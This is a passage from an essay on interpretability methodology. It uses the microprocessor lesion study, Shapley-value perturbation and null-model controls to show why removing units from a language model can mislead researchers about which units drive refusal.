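Testing the model's other abilities would expose both kinds of breakdown. But removing a unit can also stop one behaviour, leave others intact and still reveal little about what the unit does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, and a simulation tracks 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording disabled each of these transistors in turn, started three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and recorded whether the chip drew the first frame.

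| Games stopped | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

By the usual logic of lesion studies, some of the 186 transistors would count as "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, that any program can use. Breaking it stops a game only if the game relies on it before the first frame appears. A "Donkey Kong transistor" is therefore one that Donkey Kong happens to need before its first frame and the other two games do not.

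A rough calculation shows how easily transistors can look specialised by chance. Suppose that no transistor is tied to a particular game, and that breaking one has an independent 50% chance of stopping each game. With three games, 3/8 of the transistors would stop exactly one game and another 3/8 would stop exactly two. Jonas and Kording's counts of 186 and 200 are close to this even split. With ten games, only 10/1,024 of the transistors, or about 1%, would stop exactly one. Real transistors differ, but many of the apparent specialists would probably disappear if researchers tested more games.

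The simulation forced each transistor permanently on, which is closer to pinning a unit at its maximum than to removing its activity, so the experiment was not strictly a removal test either. A transistor that stops a game when stuck on might be harmless when stuck off.

Neuroscientists disagreed about how relevant the chip is to brains. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some who heard Jonas present the work accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He said brains have redundant circuits that can compensate for a loss, and that a brain's software is not separate from its hardware. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory largely agreed with the paper. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that losing neurons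 tends to change behaviour subtly, whereas a chip either runs or crashes, so lesions may be more informative in brains.

A language model has features of both. It is redundant, and removing units often reduces refusal without abolishing it. But it uses the same weights for every prompt, much as the chip uses the same transistors for every game. Sejnowski's point about redundancy explains why removing an important unit may have no effect. It gives no reason to think that a unit is dedicated to a behaviour just because removing it stops that behaviour and spares a few others.

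In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues used the chip to argue that researchers should break a behaviour into its component processes before they intervene on the brain. In their view, interventions can test causes, but understanding comes from behavioural experiments. Starting a game involves many processes, and so does refusing a request, which may include recognising harm, deciding to decline and writing an apology. Jonas and Kording likewise thought their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

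Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, criticised the practice of removing one part at a time. They evolved a small network that scored 337 on average at Space Invaders, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing one of its neurons along with all 11 of its connections did little damage, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. Presumably the neuron disrupted the rest of the network without that connection.

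Fakhar and Hilgetag instead removed many combinations of parts and estimated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a member contributes to a team. If v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are intact, adding part *i* changes the score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value is the average of this change over all the orders in which the parts could be added. They estimated it from 1,000 random orders. By this measure, the neuron whose removal had seemed harmless was the most influential in the network.

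Shapley values can reveal parts that single removals miss, but they can be the same for a circuit where either of two parts, A or B, is enough and a circuit that needs both. If either is enough, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If both are needed, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives A a value of 0.5 in both circuits. A high Shapley value for one behaviour also doesn't show that a part is dedicated to that behaviour.

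Selective losses sometimes identify a specialised part. In an earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. Those that no longer display video all have damage to the video card, which is specialised for display. But other parts of the computer determine what the card displays. Similarly, a late unit in a language model may only write refusals, while other parts determine when the model refuses.

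### Distinguishing control from damage

In an invented example, a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests. Removing any one of three units, P, Q or R, leaves 10 replies with a refusal phrase, whereas removing a random unit of the same kind leaves 98.

| Measure | Intact model | Without P | Without Q | Without R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases in 100 replies | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coherent, helpful replies out of 100 | 0 | 85 | 0 | 5 |
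| Score on a mathematics test | 80% | 79% | 0% | 79% |
| Usable letters of apology out of 50 | 50 | 48 | 0 | 6 |

Reading the replies distinguishes P from Q and R. Without Q, the model mostly writes gibberish, and without R, it mostly still declines but in different words. The mathematics test also detects the problem with Q, but not the one with R. The apology letters suggest that R helps the model write apologies of any kind. Only P remains a good candidate for a unit that is specifically necessary for refusal.

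The random control does not detect any of this, because all three units have a much larger effect than a random one. The critical units that Qin and colleagues found would pass it easily, since zeroing ten random entries in one of the matrices that feed the hidden layer changed perplexity by less than 0.03 in the same small models. A random control can detect the opposite problem, where removing almost anything of the same size has a similar effect, but this requires several random draws. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing 1,000 random entries gave an average perplexity of 113 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 191, so a few draws must have done far more damage than the rest.

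*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal version of such controls. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of tests found brain activity that seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on systems known to lack the mechanism in question, called nulls, to see whether it still finds something. If *k* of B nulls show an effect at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

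p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With three random directions, as in one of the Qwen studies of refusal, p cannot fall below 1/4, however large the real effect. With ten random neurons, the number Liu used, the minimum is 1/11, or about 0.09. With twenty, p can fall below 0.05.

The right null depends on the method. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activity, can distinguish positive from negative film reviews better than chance even when the network's weights are random. A random network is therefore a useful null for probes, but not for removal tests, because it never refuses anything. A better null for refusal would be to shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless", repeat the entire search for a unit, and remove whatever the search finds. This accounts for luck in the search. Picking the best of Llama-3 8B's 160 candidate directions, for instance, is more likely to produce an effect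 by chance than testing one random direction.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats redundancy as a deeper problem for ablation, one that nulls do not solve. It also warns against measuring something other than what the claim is about. Counting missing refusal phrases and reporting the result as compliance is a clear example. According to the paper, nulls should expose much of this kind of error, but comparison with random units would not expose Q or R, so someone still has to read the replies.

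The second behaviour is the hardest control to choose. The microprocessor study suggests testing many behaviours, especially ones likely to share mechanisms with refusal. The tests could have the model write apologies, correct a false premise, or write a scene in which a character declines an invitation.

Neuropsychologists often look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs behaviour X but not Y and another impairs Y but not X. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* describes inferences from this pattern as potentially unreliable. In the chip, for example, two transistors would form a double dissociation if disabling one stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling the other stopped only Pitfall, although neither is dedicated to a game. Similarly, Khindkar and Povarova zeroed two groups of features in Gemma. Their results show that refusals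 of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model depend on partly different features, but not that either group is specialised for refusing.
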